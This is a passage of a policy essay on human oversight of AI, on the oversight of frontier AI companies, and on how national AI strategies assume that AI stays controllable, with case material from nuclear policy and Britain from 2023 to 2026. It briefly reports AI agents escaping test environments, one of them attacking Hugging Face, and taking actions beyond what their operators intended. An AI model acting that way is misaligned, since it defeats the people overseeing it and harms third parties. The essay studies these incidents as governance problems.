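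Sterz and colleagues list four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective at reducing risk. She needs *causal power*, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A disconnected stop button would not give her that power. She needs *epistemic access*, meaning that she knows enough to see that a risk is coming and what would avert it. She needs *self-control* to make a decision and carry it out, which is difficult if she is exhausted or has watched an uneventful screen for hours. She also needs *fitting intentions*, because a racist who oversees university admissions might have all the power and knowledge he needs and use them to make the results worse.

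On this account, people who meet the first three conditions are morally responsible for what happens. A moral crumple zone therefore exists wherever an organisation blames someone who lacked power, knowledge or self-control.

Article 14 covers some of these conditions better than others. It provides causal power by requiring that overseers be able to override and stop the system, and it helps with knowledge by requiring that they be able to understand the system and interpret its output. Sterz and colleagues point out that the article mentions a system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need both. A loan officer can't tell that a refusal is wrong if she doesn't know that the software has the wrong income for the applicant. The article barely addresses intentions, which are hard to regulate, and automation bias is the only psychological problem it names, though boredom and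 time pressure can be just as damaging.

The four conditions suggest practical changes. An overseer could form her own opinion before she sees the machine's output. Training could include deliberate errors so that she learns to recognize them. Software could decide the clear cases and pass on only those with several plausible answers, an approach that has improved accuracy on certain tasks. Accountability is harder to get right, because an employee who has to justify every override in writing may pay more attention or may simply stop overriding.

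Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. They sensibly treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on the setting, so a regulator would have to decide how many missed errors to tolerate before using the conditions as a pass-or-fail test.

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes fail, through incompetence or bad incentives, and asks how institutions can limit the damage. Democracies similarly hold elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions because they don't fully trust anyone in office.

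He distinguishes overseers who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor with a diagnostic program, from those who review it later, such as an auditor or an appeals board. He then proposes six principles. Organisations should *justify* their use of AI and of human oversight. Auditors should have *limited terms*, so that they don't depend on one client. *Groups* should make some decisions. Oversight bodies should have *limited powers* and check one another. People should be able to *appeal and hold overseers to account*, and *transparency* should let the public see how oversight works and how well it performs.

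Laux draws on Green for the principle of justification. Green would require public agencies to show that people can oversee a system before the agencies adopt it, running experiments if no evidence exists. This would supply the measurement that Article 14 lacks. It works best for safety, because most people agree on what counts as an injury. Testing whether overseers make decisions fairer would require agreement on what is fair.

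Laux admits that the principles can conflict. An auditor who has to leave after three years may be more independent but understand the system less well. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes. The two-person rule for face recognition may deter abuse, but Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to gain much accuracy from pooling their judgements.

Laux wrote mainly about public institutions, before agents were common. Reviewing a decision afterwards helps much less if an agent has already sent money. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies should restrict in advance what an agent can do, since they can't rely on reviewing its decisions.

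### Who watches the frontier companies

Article 14 does not help with an unreleased model in a company's test environment, which has no deployer to assign an overseer. In the United States, the White House Accord of September 2026 is supposed to provide overseers for the companies that build such models. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might use, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

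An internal team probably knows the most and can act quickly, but its power depends on executives, who may not want to delay a product. An outside auditor depends less on executives, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Laux warns that auditors who want repeat commissions may be lenient with clients. His remedy, rotating auditors, would fit the accord well. The directors on the accord's board committee have power over executives, but they meet only occasionally and rely on what others tell them.

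None of these watchers is a public official who can order a company to stop, and the accord doesn't cover developers who haven't signed it. The accord still makes it more likely that somebody outside management will hear about a dangerous model, which is useful if that person has somewhere to take the warning. A duty to inform a named government agency would help, even if the agency had to ask Congress for the power to act.

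The European Commission has more legal power, but that power may not cover testing. The Next Web reported in October that, after the test-environment incidents of summer 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

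In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing or development done before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The legislators' reasons, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are that the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

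A company that was testing an unreleased model therefore has a serious argument. The argument is weaker if the model was already on sale. It is also weaker if employees were using it for ordinary work, such as writing the company's software, because the company may then have put it into service for more than research.

The legislators also excluded "testing in real world conditions" from the second part of the exemption. An agent that attacks a real website is plainly acting in the real world, but the company can reply that it had planned an isolated test and the agent got out. If courts accepted this, a company that failed to contain its agent would avoid rules that might apply to a competitor who openly planned a test on the internet. The Commission has good reason to resist such a strange result.

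Even under the exemption, companies must obey other EU laws, so a victim of hacking has some protection. But those laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened and don't put anyone in charge of watching the test. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers models in development, but it can't extend the scope of the law behind it. If the lawyers are right, only the company has a clear duty to keep watch at the stage when the known incidents occurred.

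### Countries that only import AI

Most countries have no frontier developer to supervise. Suppose Ghana's health ministry buys diagnostic software from a European company, which built it on an American model. The operators and deployers are in Ghana, but the people who understand the software are abroad. The American company then updates its model, and the software becomes worse at reading scans from the machines that Ghanaian hospitals use. The European company doesn't notice, because its test scans come from newer machines.

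The arrangements described above would do little for these hospitals. Under the AI Act, providers report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occur, or in some cases to the AI Office, and Ghana isn't a member state. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the American company's board. Ghana's government could pass a law like Article 14, but a foreign company might prefer to leave a small market rather than redesign its product. Importers do benefit indirectly from rules elsewhere, but only when European customers have the same faults, since a company that repairs a fault for them will probably repair it for everyone.

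The ministry could ask for advance notice of every update and the right to keep the old version for a while. It would be more likely to get both if it negotiated jointly with neighbouring countries. It could also keep a few hundred local scans with diagnoses that doctors have already confirmed, and run the software on them after each update. A small team could do this without waiting for a foreign company to report a fault, as long as the ministry assigned someone the task.

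## How shared visions of technology form

Officials usually begin a national AI strategy with a picture of the country they want AI to help build, rather than a list of premises. The picture includes premises they don't think to state. If it shows doctors with more time for their patients because software does the paperwork, officials are assuming that the software works and follows instructions. A picture like this that a society shares is a sociotechnical imaginary.

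### What makes a vision an imaginary

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" in a comparison of American and South Korean nuclear policy. It defined these as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that show in how a nation designs and carries out its scientific and technological projects. *Future Imperfect* (Jasanoff, 2015) revised the definition to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Negotiating the future of AI*). These visions rest on shared ideas of how people should live together, which science and technology can help bring about. The revised definition also lets scholars apply the term to companies, social movements and professional societies (Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, *Shaping the future*).

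President Kennedy's plan to put a man on the moon meets all the conditions for a sociotechnical imaginary. It was *collectively held*, because thousands of people worked on it and millions wanted it to succeed. The Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* explains that one person's vision doesn't count until others share it and people start trying to make it real. The plan was also *institutionally stabilised*, meaning that budgets, agencies and laws kept it going after Kennedy died in 1963, until the landing in 1969.

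The plan was also *publicly performed*, in speeches to Congress and at Rice University, and later in televised launches. Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR*, warns that "performative" has a different meaning in her own method, which studies how words help create the things they describe. A minister's launch event for an AI strategy is a public performance even if it doesn't change what anybody builds.

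*Desirable* is the least obvious condition, since much of the persuasion relies on fear. According to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, Jasanoff includes it because she thinks efforts to build new technological futures start from hopes of social progress, even when anxieties accompany them. But when Kennedy spoke, Americans still remembered the shock of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. Harvard STS Program's *Resources*, a guide to speeches and reports of this kind, describes how official texts keep pairing promises about science with "negative imaginaries" of crisis or falling behind other nations.

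Carrigan (2021) remarks in *The voyages of concepts* that the definition combines many elements. A vision can easily meet some of them and not others. The Canadian government's vision of a Canada "where AI is not a threat" has institutions behind it and is performed in public, but half of Canadians regard AI as a threat, so it isn't clear that Canadians collectively hold it.

### Ideologies, frames, myths and expectations

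Several older concepts cover similar ground. Suppose a health minister announces that AI will put an end to long waits for treatment.

Her forecast that waiting times will halve by 2030 is an *expectation*. It may turn out wrong, but hospitals will hire and buy based on it, which is why sociologists say that expectations help produce the future they describe. She also gives the problem a *frame* by attributing the waits to a shortage of technology, when the cause could equally be a shortage of nurses. Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* distinguishes imaginaries from such frames because imaginaries are less explicit and less tied to a single issue.

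The belief that private companies generally run services better than the state does is part of an *ideology*, and it would apply to hospital laundries as much as to AI. The concepts of ideology and the imaginary share a history. Nerlich (2015) recounts that the word "imaginary" entered academic use in the 1950s and 60s through a critique of Soviet ideology.

A *myth* is a story that lasts because it satisfies a wish, like the story of the machine that never makes mistakes. The communication scholar Vincent Mosco wrote that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) gives the example of general AI, which always seems to be about to arrive. AI has come much closer to that goal since then, so the example is weaker now, but Mosco's definition still holds because it allows a myth to come true.

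The minister's larger picture of a country where machines do the routine work and doctors have time to talk becomes an imaginary once the ministry pays for it, hospitals reorganise around it and voters expect it. An imaginary can contain the forecast, the frame, the ideology and the myth, but it is harder to argue with than any of them. Anyone can check the forecast in 2030, and a nurses' union can attack the frame, but no sentence in the minister's speech states the whole picture. People tend to take for granted a deep-seated vision they grew up with, so the Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* recommends comparing countries. Jasanoff and Kim's nuclear study made such a comparison for a technology that frightened people from the start.

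### The atom in two countries

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government had to explain why the same technology should power people's homes. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Eisenhower separated the peaceful atom from the bomb, but nuclear power still seemed dangerous. Jasanoff and Kim argue that the government responded mainly by presenting itself as the responsible regulator of a "potentially runaway technology" that had to be contained. "Containment" was also the word for the concrete shell around a reactor and for American policy towards the Soviet Union.

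Jasanoff and Kim insist that Americans went on connecting nuclear power with the bomb even when nobody mentioned the connection. Two media researchers had found that the mushroom cloud seldom appeared in coverage of nuclear power during the decade that included the accident at Three Mile Island. Jasanoff and Kim call this finding misleading and cite a Google image search that returned some 40,800 mushroom clouds. An image search from the 2000s is poor evidence of what newspapers printed around 1979. Jasanoff and Kim argue more convincingly that an association can influence people even if nobody prints it.

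American law treated the danger as real but limited. Congress capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978. The insurance operators had to carry and the total sum available both grew, and the total eventually reached about $10 billion.

Some of the court cases that *Containing the Atom* cites show how judges dealt with doubts about containment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain wastes, once in permanent storage, would have no significant effect on the environment, although the country had no permanent storage for them at the time. Opponents challenged this explicit assumption of controllability in court, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let it stand, reasoning that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

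In the same year the Court decided a case about Three Mile Island, where a reactor had partly melted down in March 1979. The owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor next to it, and a residents' group argued that the regulator had to consider the psychological harm of living beside it. The Court disagreed, because environmental law covered effects on the physical environment and the risk of an accident was not such an effect. On this view, if a responsible state has contained the danger, the regulator does not have to consider the fear that remains.

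The US Department of Energy was more candid about the limits of containment in its plans for buried waste. In 1999 it began burying military waste in New Mexico, and it has acknowledged that the engineered barriers there remain vulnerable. It therefore planned "permanent markers" to keep people from accidentally digging into the site long after the present government is gone.

South Korea imported nuclear technology and gave it a different meaning. In 1947 one of its leading newspapers ran a column called "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". President Park Chung Hee's authoritarian constitution of 1972 included an article on developing the economy and, for that purpose, science and technology. Jasanoff and Kim call the Korean vision "atoms for development". The reactor was a sign that a poor country was becoming modern, and the possibility of losing control of the reactor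 had little place in this vision.

Korean rules reflected this. In 1975 an operator could owe at most 3 billion won, about $6.2 million, after an accident. The government had raised the limit to 50 billion won by 2001, still far below the American total. A low limit saves developers money but can leave neighbours with large losses after an accident.

In the days after Three Mile Island, Korean newspapers ran several articles about the safety of the country's nuclear plants. When two planned reactors at Yŏnggwang became controversial in 1988, the science ministry invited international experts to examine the design and calm the public. In 1992, after an uproar over a waste site on Anmyŏn Island, another ministry set up a foundation to ease people's worries. Korean officials treated public anxiety as something to relieve, much like the Canadian government with AI.

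Even opponents of nuclear power shared part of the vision. When South Korea offered to supply reactors to North Korea, many activists who disliked nuclear power at home welcomed the plan because it might reduce tension and help ordinary North Koreans. In the rural town of Buan, residents fought over a proposed waste repository between 2003 and 2005. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* finds that their ideas of a good future stayed at the margins of nuclear policy. To find a region that would take the waste, the government offered to compensate for the burdens of development with more development. It promised a $300 million subsidy, an annual fee and the headquarters of the national nuclear company.

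Shared visions don't explain every difference between the two countries, because a military government can ignore objections without one. But the comparison shows that states can assume that they can control a technology in quite different ways. American officials saw control as a job for the state, with an agency and a budget, so people could at least ask them how it was going. In South Korea, control seemed to come with technical competence, which made that question harder to ask.

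### One story in four sets of AI strategies

Bareis and Katzenbach looked for similar visions in 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They chose texts that governments officially published as AI strategy between 2016 and 2020, with at least some policy measures, and added one document from the new Biden administration. The documents include China's 2017 plan, two Pentagon strategies, a speech by President Macron, and the report of a White House summit with industry.

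The researchers first read all 14 documents without regard to country and noted recurring themes. They then grouped these into building blocks that appeared in all four countries, and worked out how the blocks formed a story. The method relies heavily on the readers' judgement, and researchers who look for one story in 14 documents will probably find one. Speeches and summit reports are also more dramatic than budgets. Still, the quoted passages are strikingly alike for governments with so little in common.

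The story begins with the idea that AI is inevitable. Some drafters present AI as a break with all of history. The report of the White House summit quotes President Trump as saying that the country was "on the verge of new technological revolutions". Others present it as a continuation of a glorious past, as when the White House adviser Michael Kratsios recalled how American oil had fuelled the world's industries and American medicine had conquered diseases. Both versions describe AI as arriving by itself, so that people can only adapt, and leave out the companies, laboratories and ministries that are building it.

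The next step is to present AI as a *necessity*. Chinese drafters call AI "a new focus of international competition", and German drafters warn that "the fast beat the slow". The Pentagon predicted that without AI the United States would be left with outdated weapons, weaker alliances and a lower standard of living. Once prosperity and security are both thought to depend on AI, a government that hesitates seems to be putting the whole society at risk.

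In the last step, governments combine *uncertainty and leadership*. They argue that because nobody knows whether AI will bring cures or mass unemployment, the country needs someone to guide it. Macron promised to build "the true renaissance that Europe needs". China's State Council called for stronger organisational leadership and "a spirit of hammering nails".

The countries want AI to bring different futures. German drafters imagined AI for manufacturing, along with self-determination for every citizen. Macron wanted AI to serve humanity and warned of an Orwellian future in which technology becomes a means of control. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers so that American workers and companies could flourish. Chinese drafters imagined AI that senses and forecasts trouble to help keep society stable. Bareis and Katzenbach therefore distinguish these imaginaries, which vary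 by country, from the narrative, which is nearly the same in all of them.

Bareis and Katzenbach also claim that strategies help bring about the futures they describe. A government that announces a vision pays for laboratories, sets rules and creates organisations, all of which make other paths harder to take. Its leaders then lose face if they don't deliver. Bareis and Katzenbach say only that this might lead to lock-in, where the chosen path becomes too hard to leave, and they expect resistance and unforeseen obstacles along the way. Their caution is right, because strategy documents can show what governments promised but not what they later found too hard to undo.

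### An unstoppable force with a driver

In this story, AI is a force that sweeps over societies, which seems to leave leaders little to decide. Bareis and Katzenbach call the turn to leadership a "somewhat inconsistent departure" from what came before. They explain that it is useful to politicians because an uncertain and slightly frightening future makes people want someone to take charge.

A government could defend itself by saying that it can influence how AI is used even if it can't stop AI's development. France can't prevent the rest of the world from developing AI, but it can decide whether its own money goes to hospitals or to weapons. Macron made both points close together, saying that the revolution is happening today and that "we have to choose". So only the more extravagant passages, in which AI leaves people with nothing to do but adapt, directly contradict the promise of leadership.

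That promise assumes that AI can be controlled. This is an inference from the study, not one of its findings, because Bareis and Katzenbach write about whether leaders can steer AI's place in society, not whether an operator can stop a system. But steering AI's place in society depends on being able to control the systems themselves. A president who brings AI into hospitals for the sake of patients can keep his promise only if the AI does what the hospitals want.

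RAND's method of supposing a premise false makes the dependence clearer. If nobody could reliably correct or stop advanced AI, a government that had kept open the option of doing without it could fall back on that option. A government that has declared AI both inevitable and necessary has given up this fallback, so its promise of a good future depends entirely on control. The drafters of its strategy may also be reluctant to discuss whether AI can be controlled, since the public is unlikely to welcome a technology described as both inevitable and uncontrollable.

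China's 2017 plan is the clearest example. It calls for AI that can "take the initiative in decision-making and reactions" in order to keep society stable. Giving machines more initiative would increase the state's control only if the machines stayed under that control. All these strategies date from a time when most AI did one narrow job, and it was fairly safe to assume that such software would stay under control.

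American officials described nuclear reactors as a technology that might run out of control, and they created a regulator to watch them. The AI strategies that Bareis and Katzenbach studied instead describe progress as running ahead of countries, and the usual remedy for a country that fears being left behind is to move faster.

### From a few people to a government

Jasanoff describes four phases that imaginaries go through, according to *Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, eds, Dreamscapes of Modernity* (BSLS, 2017), a review of the book that contains her revised definition. A vision usually originates with a few people, often members of an elite. Institutions embed it, other people resist it, and if it survives, it extends to new places.

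One of the book's cases is Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who drove British expansion in southern Africa. His vision of progress became real through "skills, labour, connections, money, and machines", as Jasanoff puts it in a line quoted in TORCH's *Dreaming Ideas into the World*. Achieving it also involved subjugating the people who dug the pits and laid the rails. For them it was never a desirable future, so "collectively held" can't mean that everybody agreed.

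Several visions of AI still compete. In 40 interviews, people working on AI in Germany, the United States and China described how they and others in their field imagine the future of AI. They came from industry, government, universities, the media and campaign groups, though none of the Chinese interviewees came from the last two. The table lists the dominant visions.

| Country | Vision | Main supporters |
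|---|---|---|
| Germany | Sovereignty in the AI race through good regulation | Government, industry associations, NGOs |
| Germany | AI as a tool under human control | Academics, NGOs, parts of industry |
| Germany | Cooperation across sectors and borders | Industry and its allies, unions |
| United States | Winning the AI race and staying dominant | Government, industry lobbyists |
| United States | AI as the key technology, with companies regulating themselves | Industry |
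| United States | AI as a tool that depends on people | Academics, NGOs, journalists, some industry researchers |
| China | AI as a trustworthy solution to social problems | Many different groups |
| China | A superpower that stumbles, partly for lack of chips | Many different groups |
| China | A technology culture that chases quick returns | Many different groups |

Jasanoff defines imaginaries as visions of desirable futures. A stumbling superpower and an impatient technology culture are hardly desirable, so these two pictures of China look more like complaints about an imaginary than imaginaries themselves. They are still useful evidence of disagreement in a country where few people can object in public.

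People in all three countries see AI development as a race, and they all seem to feel behind. Americans worry that China will overtake them. Chinese interviewees asked why their country had not produced ChatGPT, and some admired European privacy law as a perfect set of rules. Germans feared that the United States and China would make Europe irrelevant. A vision like this can spread even if nobody finds the future it promises attractive, because each country only has to believe that the others are racing.

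Shared visions of technology can start with companies or with governments. In the United States, companies lobby for the AI race, and officials adopt the idea easily because it is expressed in the familiar language of economic growth. Companies also fund much university research and some of the campaign groups that criticise them, and people move between companies, universities and campaign groups. In Germany and China, companies took up visions that their governments had promoted. Funding can spread a vision even if few people believe in it. One Chinese interviewee who had studied in Britain was told that he might as well stay abroad if his business wasn't about AI, because government support went only to AI and chips.

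The main resistance in Germany and the United States comes from people who call AI a tool. They dislike both utopias and tales of killer robots, and they want companies to be held responsible for what their products do. One American compared AI to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. A German interviewee said that AI can be used for everything as long as a human makes the final decision.

This view usefully corrects talk of unstoppable forces by drawing attention back to the people who build AI and profit from it. But it takes controllability even more for granted than the strategies do. A hammer stays where its owner puts it down, unlike the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face. The critics would rightly insist that somebody was responsible for that agent, but that responsibility did not keep it under control.

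## Why the assumptions persist

Many recent national AI strategies, including the White House's 2025 action plan, still rest on the unstated assumption that AI will stay under control. Governments have had plenty of chances to question this assumption, because they revise their strategies every few years and AI has changed enormously since Canada published the first one in 2017.

Scholars have proposed several mechanisms that could keep such an assumption in place. None of them shows that the assumption is false, since a government that believes AI is controllable only because its neighbours do could still be right.

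### Copying between governments

A drafter with a deadline reads other countries' strategies, borrows their headings and fills them in. If none of those headings covers losing control of AI, the new strategy probably won't cover it either, even if nobody decided to leave it out.

National AI strategies are alike. Faveri and Bhasin recorded the goals, approaches and principles in each of the 74 strategies they studied. They found that 71 support national AI research, 68 endorse ethical use, 61 aim to build national capacity and 59 aim for AI leadership. Fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation, and only 23 include human rights among their goals. The strategies became more alike after 2020.

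Faveri and Bhasin drew their codebook's entries from the strategies themselves, so a subject that came up often should have its own entry. Loss of control and human oversight have none, and the nearest entries are "Ensure Safety and Security" and "Safe and Responsible AI". But a broad entry can hide a specific passage. Britain's 2021 strategy is presumably in the sample, and a coder would have had to put its promise to assess the risk of non-aligned AI under a general entry.

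The best evidence of copying comes from Africa. African Union members' AI strategies closely follow the Union's own strategy and contain only two goals that it lacks. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the regional strategy as a template. Nordic and Baltic countries also have a regional strategy, but departed from it much more often.

Copying may also be safer for officials. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) discusses the idea that governments tell the same stories about AI to avoid blame. If a policy fails, an official who followed everyone else is easier to defend than one who tried something unusual. One of the three researchers sat on national drafting committees, and they say their informal observations fit this idea.

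However, similar texts don't prove copying, because countries with similar problems may write similar things independently. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that the causes "remain underexplored". Copying also can't explain why the first strategy left its assumptions unstated.

Borrowed wording can spread doubts about control as well as omissions. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU identified a risk of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act (2024). European legislators apparently borrowed it, although they put it in a paragraph that creates no duties.

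### Commitments that are hard to undo

Suppose a ministry runs its benefits service on one company's AI and cloud. To leave, it would have to rewrite its applications, move large amounts of data, replace its login and monitoring systems, and retrain its staff. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, describes such switching costs. A minister may prefer not to find out whether the system is hard to correct, because there would be no affordable solution if it were.

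Agencies and standards can have the same effect. The staff of a government office created to promote AI have a reason to think that promotion is safe. Once engineers have written a standard for stop buttons and auditors have learned to check them, many people's work depends on stop buttons being the right solution. This lock-in could preserve an assumption even if nobody in the ministry still believed it.

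Tran suggests checking whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the authority to order a correction, and whether a workable alternative still exists after the government has committed itself ("retained option value"). An audit office that can only publish criticism fails the first check, and a ministry that has dismissed everyone who could do the job by hand probably fails the second.

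These are good questions, but Tran's review of 72 works is mainly conceptual, and Tran concedes that published national indicators leave the possibility of exit "largely unmeasured". Drafters were also taking control for granted by 2017, before most governments had spent much on AI, so lock-in can explain only why the assumption lasted.

### Reassurance

Schmid and colleagues found that American, Chinese and European drafters treat AI's risks as manageable, and they connect this to a need for *ontological security*. The term refers to a stable sense of who one is, whereas ordinary security is about survival. People get this sense from routines and from a basic trust that things will generally work out. A state has it when its officials can keep seeing the state as a protector.

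AI disturbs this self-image because nobody knows what it will bring. Officials respond by dividing the unknown into separate risks and assigning each one a test, a design requirement or a research programme. This work is familiar and reassures them that they are protecting people. A danger that no test or rule could deal with would undermine that belief, so they have a reason not to dwell on it.

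Some of the documents fit this account well. An American advisory commission called AI so important that electricity was "not even comparable", but it also made this unsettling technology part of a familiar national success story by recalling Thomas Edison's humility about his discoveries.

The theory also explains how a government can feel secure while becoming less safe. Ministers who build military AI because a rival is building it are doing what protectors are supposed to do, even if the resulting arms race endangers everyone.

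The theory's main weakness is that it fits almost anything. Schmid and colleagues think China's relatively short treatment of risks may make a smooth future easier to imagine. They accept that the EU's long lists of risks can make people anxious, but interpret them as a way of seeking security too. Because they studied documents, they also can't tell whether officials felt more secure after publishing them.

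### Hope and fear in the same document

Bucher and colleagues studied how drafters persuade by analysing 22 European strategies (1,068 pages) published between September 2017 and February 2020 and interviewing three policy experts who had worked on such texts.

National AI strategies typically attach values to AI, for instance by promising that it will serve people. They also make AI feel familiar. The Czech strategy notes that the word "robot" comes from a Czech writer, and the Icelandic strategy notes that factories have used robots since the 1960s. The strategies also create urgency by pairing hope with fear. The Belgian strategy says that AI "can set us free", but that Belgium is "at risk of falling behind".

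Familiar comparisons between AI and earlier technologies probably matter most for assumptions about controllability. If AI is like the steam engine, the methods that made steam engines safe should work for AI too. Bucher and colleagues observe that such comparisons present AI as "knowable" and thus potentially manageable.

The fears that Bucher and colleagues quote include mass unemployment, biased recruiting software, breaches of privacy and defeat in a technological race. A government can offer a programme against each of these, and none of the quoted fears is about a system that nobody can stop.

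One policy adviser complained of "hysteria" about AI, spread especially by the media, and Bucher and colleagues interpret the strategies partly as attempts to calm it. A drafter with that aim has little reason to mention loss of control.

As a check, the researchers ran the strategies through a program that scores the emotional tone of each sentence. Most were largely neutral or positive with some negative passages throughout, though Austria's and Iceland's were more negative. This is weak support, since the program was designed for social media posts and a road safety plan would probably show a similar mixture.

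Bucher and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure readers' feelings or trace effects on anyone's actions. Their study shows how drafters make a controllable future attractive, but it can't show that this keeps people believing in that future.

### Industry influence

AI companies know their products better than regulators do, so regulators ask them for help. The companies can then present the solution they prefer as the neutral, technical one. Regulators end up treating the dangers of AI as engineering problems, which the companies seem best placed to solve.

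Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) argue in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* that this has happened in the EU. They compared the 2019 ethics guidelines by the EU's expert group, the 2024 AI Act and the 2025 Code of Practice, coding each for features such as the future it promises, the risks it names and the people it makes responsible.

In 2019 the experts warned that no code of ethics could replace ethical reasoning, and they wanted the public involved. Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that by 2025 trust in a model had come to depend on documentation, such as test results, risk reports and records of each new version. They conclude that the code presents the risks as technically manageable, and note that the tech industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other.

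However, they did not trace any particular clause to a lobbyist, and officials might also have chosen documentation because they can check it. The code also does not fit well with the idea that industry influence kept the subject of control out of European rules. Oleart and Flores Moleón call it much more industry-oriented than the 2019 guidelines, but it defines loss of control and makes companies plan for it. Industry influence is easier to see in who makes the decisions, since each company judges for itself how wide a safety margin it needs.

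Oleart and Flores Moleón also describe artificial general intelligence as a "longstanding myth" that Silicon Valley's leaders use. A government that agreed with them would worry more about the power of AI companies but would have even less reason to ask whether those companies can control what they build.

### Simpler explanations

Governments may keep quiet about doubts that they can control AI because a country that announced them could lose investment to other countries while its rivals carried on developing AI.

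Officials may also know too little about AI to question these assumptions. A small team covering schools, chips and hospitals in one strategy may include nobody who has tested a model.

Loss of control may also be missing from AI strategies because governments cover it in other documents. The same may be true of national security, which only 15 of the 74 strategies list as a goal. Faveri and Bhasin note that countries may have separate security strategies. Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy, for example, discusses AI throughout.

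Finally, it may have been reasonable to assume that AI would stay controllable. More of the 74 strategies date from 2019 than from any other year, and AI was narrow enough then that a chapter on runaway systems would have seemed unnecessary. This explains why governments first made the assumption better than why they still hold it, unless officials still think loss of control is unlikely.

These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions.

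| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Copying | Silences and doubts both spread from influential texts to later ones |
| Lock-in | Officials change their words before they change their budgets |
| Reassurance | Officials name a danger only when they can offer a remedy |
| Emotional narrative | Drafters choose fears that their own programme can relieve |
| Industry influence | Rules leave the most important judgements to companies |
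| Competition | Countries near the front of the race express the least doubt |
| Lack of expertise | Doubts appear after a government hires specialists |
| Remit | Another law or strategy deals with control |
| Reasonable bet | Officials change their minds when the evidence changes |

They are easiest to tell apart when a government changes what it says about AI, as the British and American governments both have.

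### Britain from 2023 to 2026

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak (2023) raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He placed it among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He also promised the public "peace of mind" three times. As the reassurance theory predicts, Sunak introduced the danger and the protector together.

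Sunak spoke openly about the danger, and his remedy was to set up the AI Safety Institute to test new models. He declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. That is a fair question, but hiring experts and waiting for their answer makes sense only if there is time to wait. His plan therefore assumed that any harm would come gradually, and he left that assumption unstated.

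In February 2025, under a new government, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, focused on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle promised to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". Such a danger comes from people, and it depends on AI doing what those people want.

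Many observers thought the government had changed course. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's language with American calls that month to be less risk-averse about AI. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that ministers were turning from safety to national security.

Ten days after the announcement, however, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He listed the same crimes and weapons, then added that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. On the same day, he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

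The institute's later work supports him. In May 2025 the trade association techUK (2025) described keeping AI under meaningful human control as one of the institute's crucial subjects. AISI lists "risks from autonomous systems" among its research priorities.

So the renaming changed the tone but not the premise. Competition explains the new tone fairly well, because the government was courting AI companies and announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. The remit explanation accounts for the decision to drop bias, which other parts of Kyle's department handle. Lock-in may explain why the work on control continued, so it can apparently preserve doubts about control as well as assumptions. By 2025 the institute had staff, methods and access to companies' models, and it kept them through a change of government and a change of name.

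The premise came into question in 2026. On 7 September, after the summer's incidents, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions "beyond what their operators intended" (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He said that as models became more capable, people's ability to control them "must advance with them".

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could advance faster than humans can control it, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham was seeking an international deal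 in response to a danger that Sunak had called most unlikely three years earlier.

The reasonable-bet explanation predicts this, because the evidence changed first and ministers' statements followed within months. The expertise explanation also fits, since the warning came from specialists the government had hired to look for such problems. The two are hard to separate here, because without the institute, ministers might have read about the same incidents and treated them as ordinary hacking.

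The reassurance theory fits the evidence less well. Burnham offered a remedy, but an official body admitted that the existing remedies may fail, which is not reassuring.

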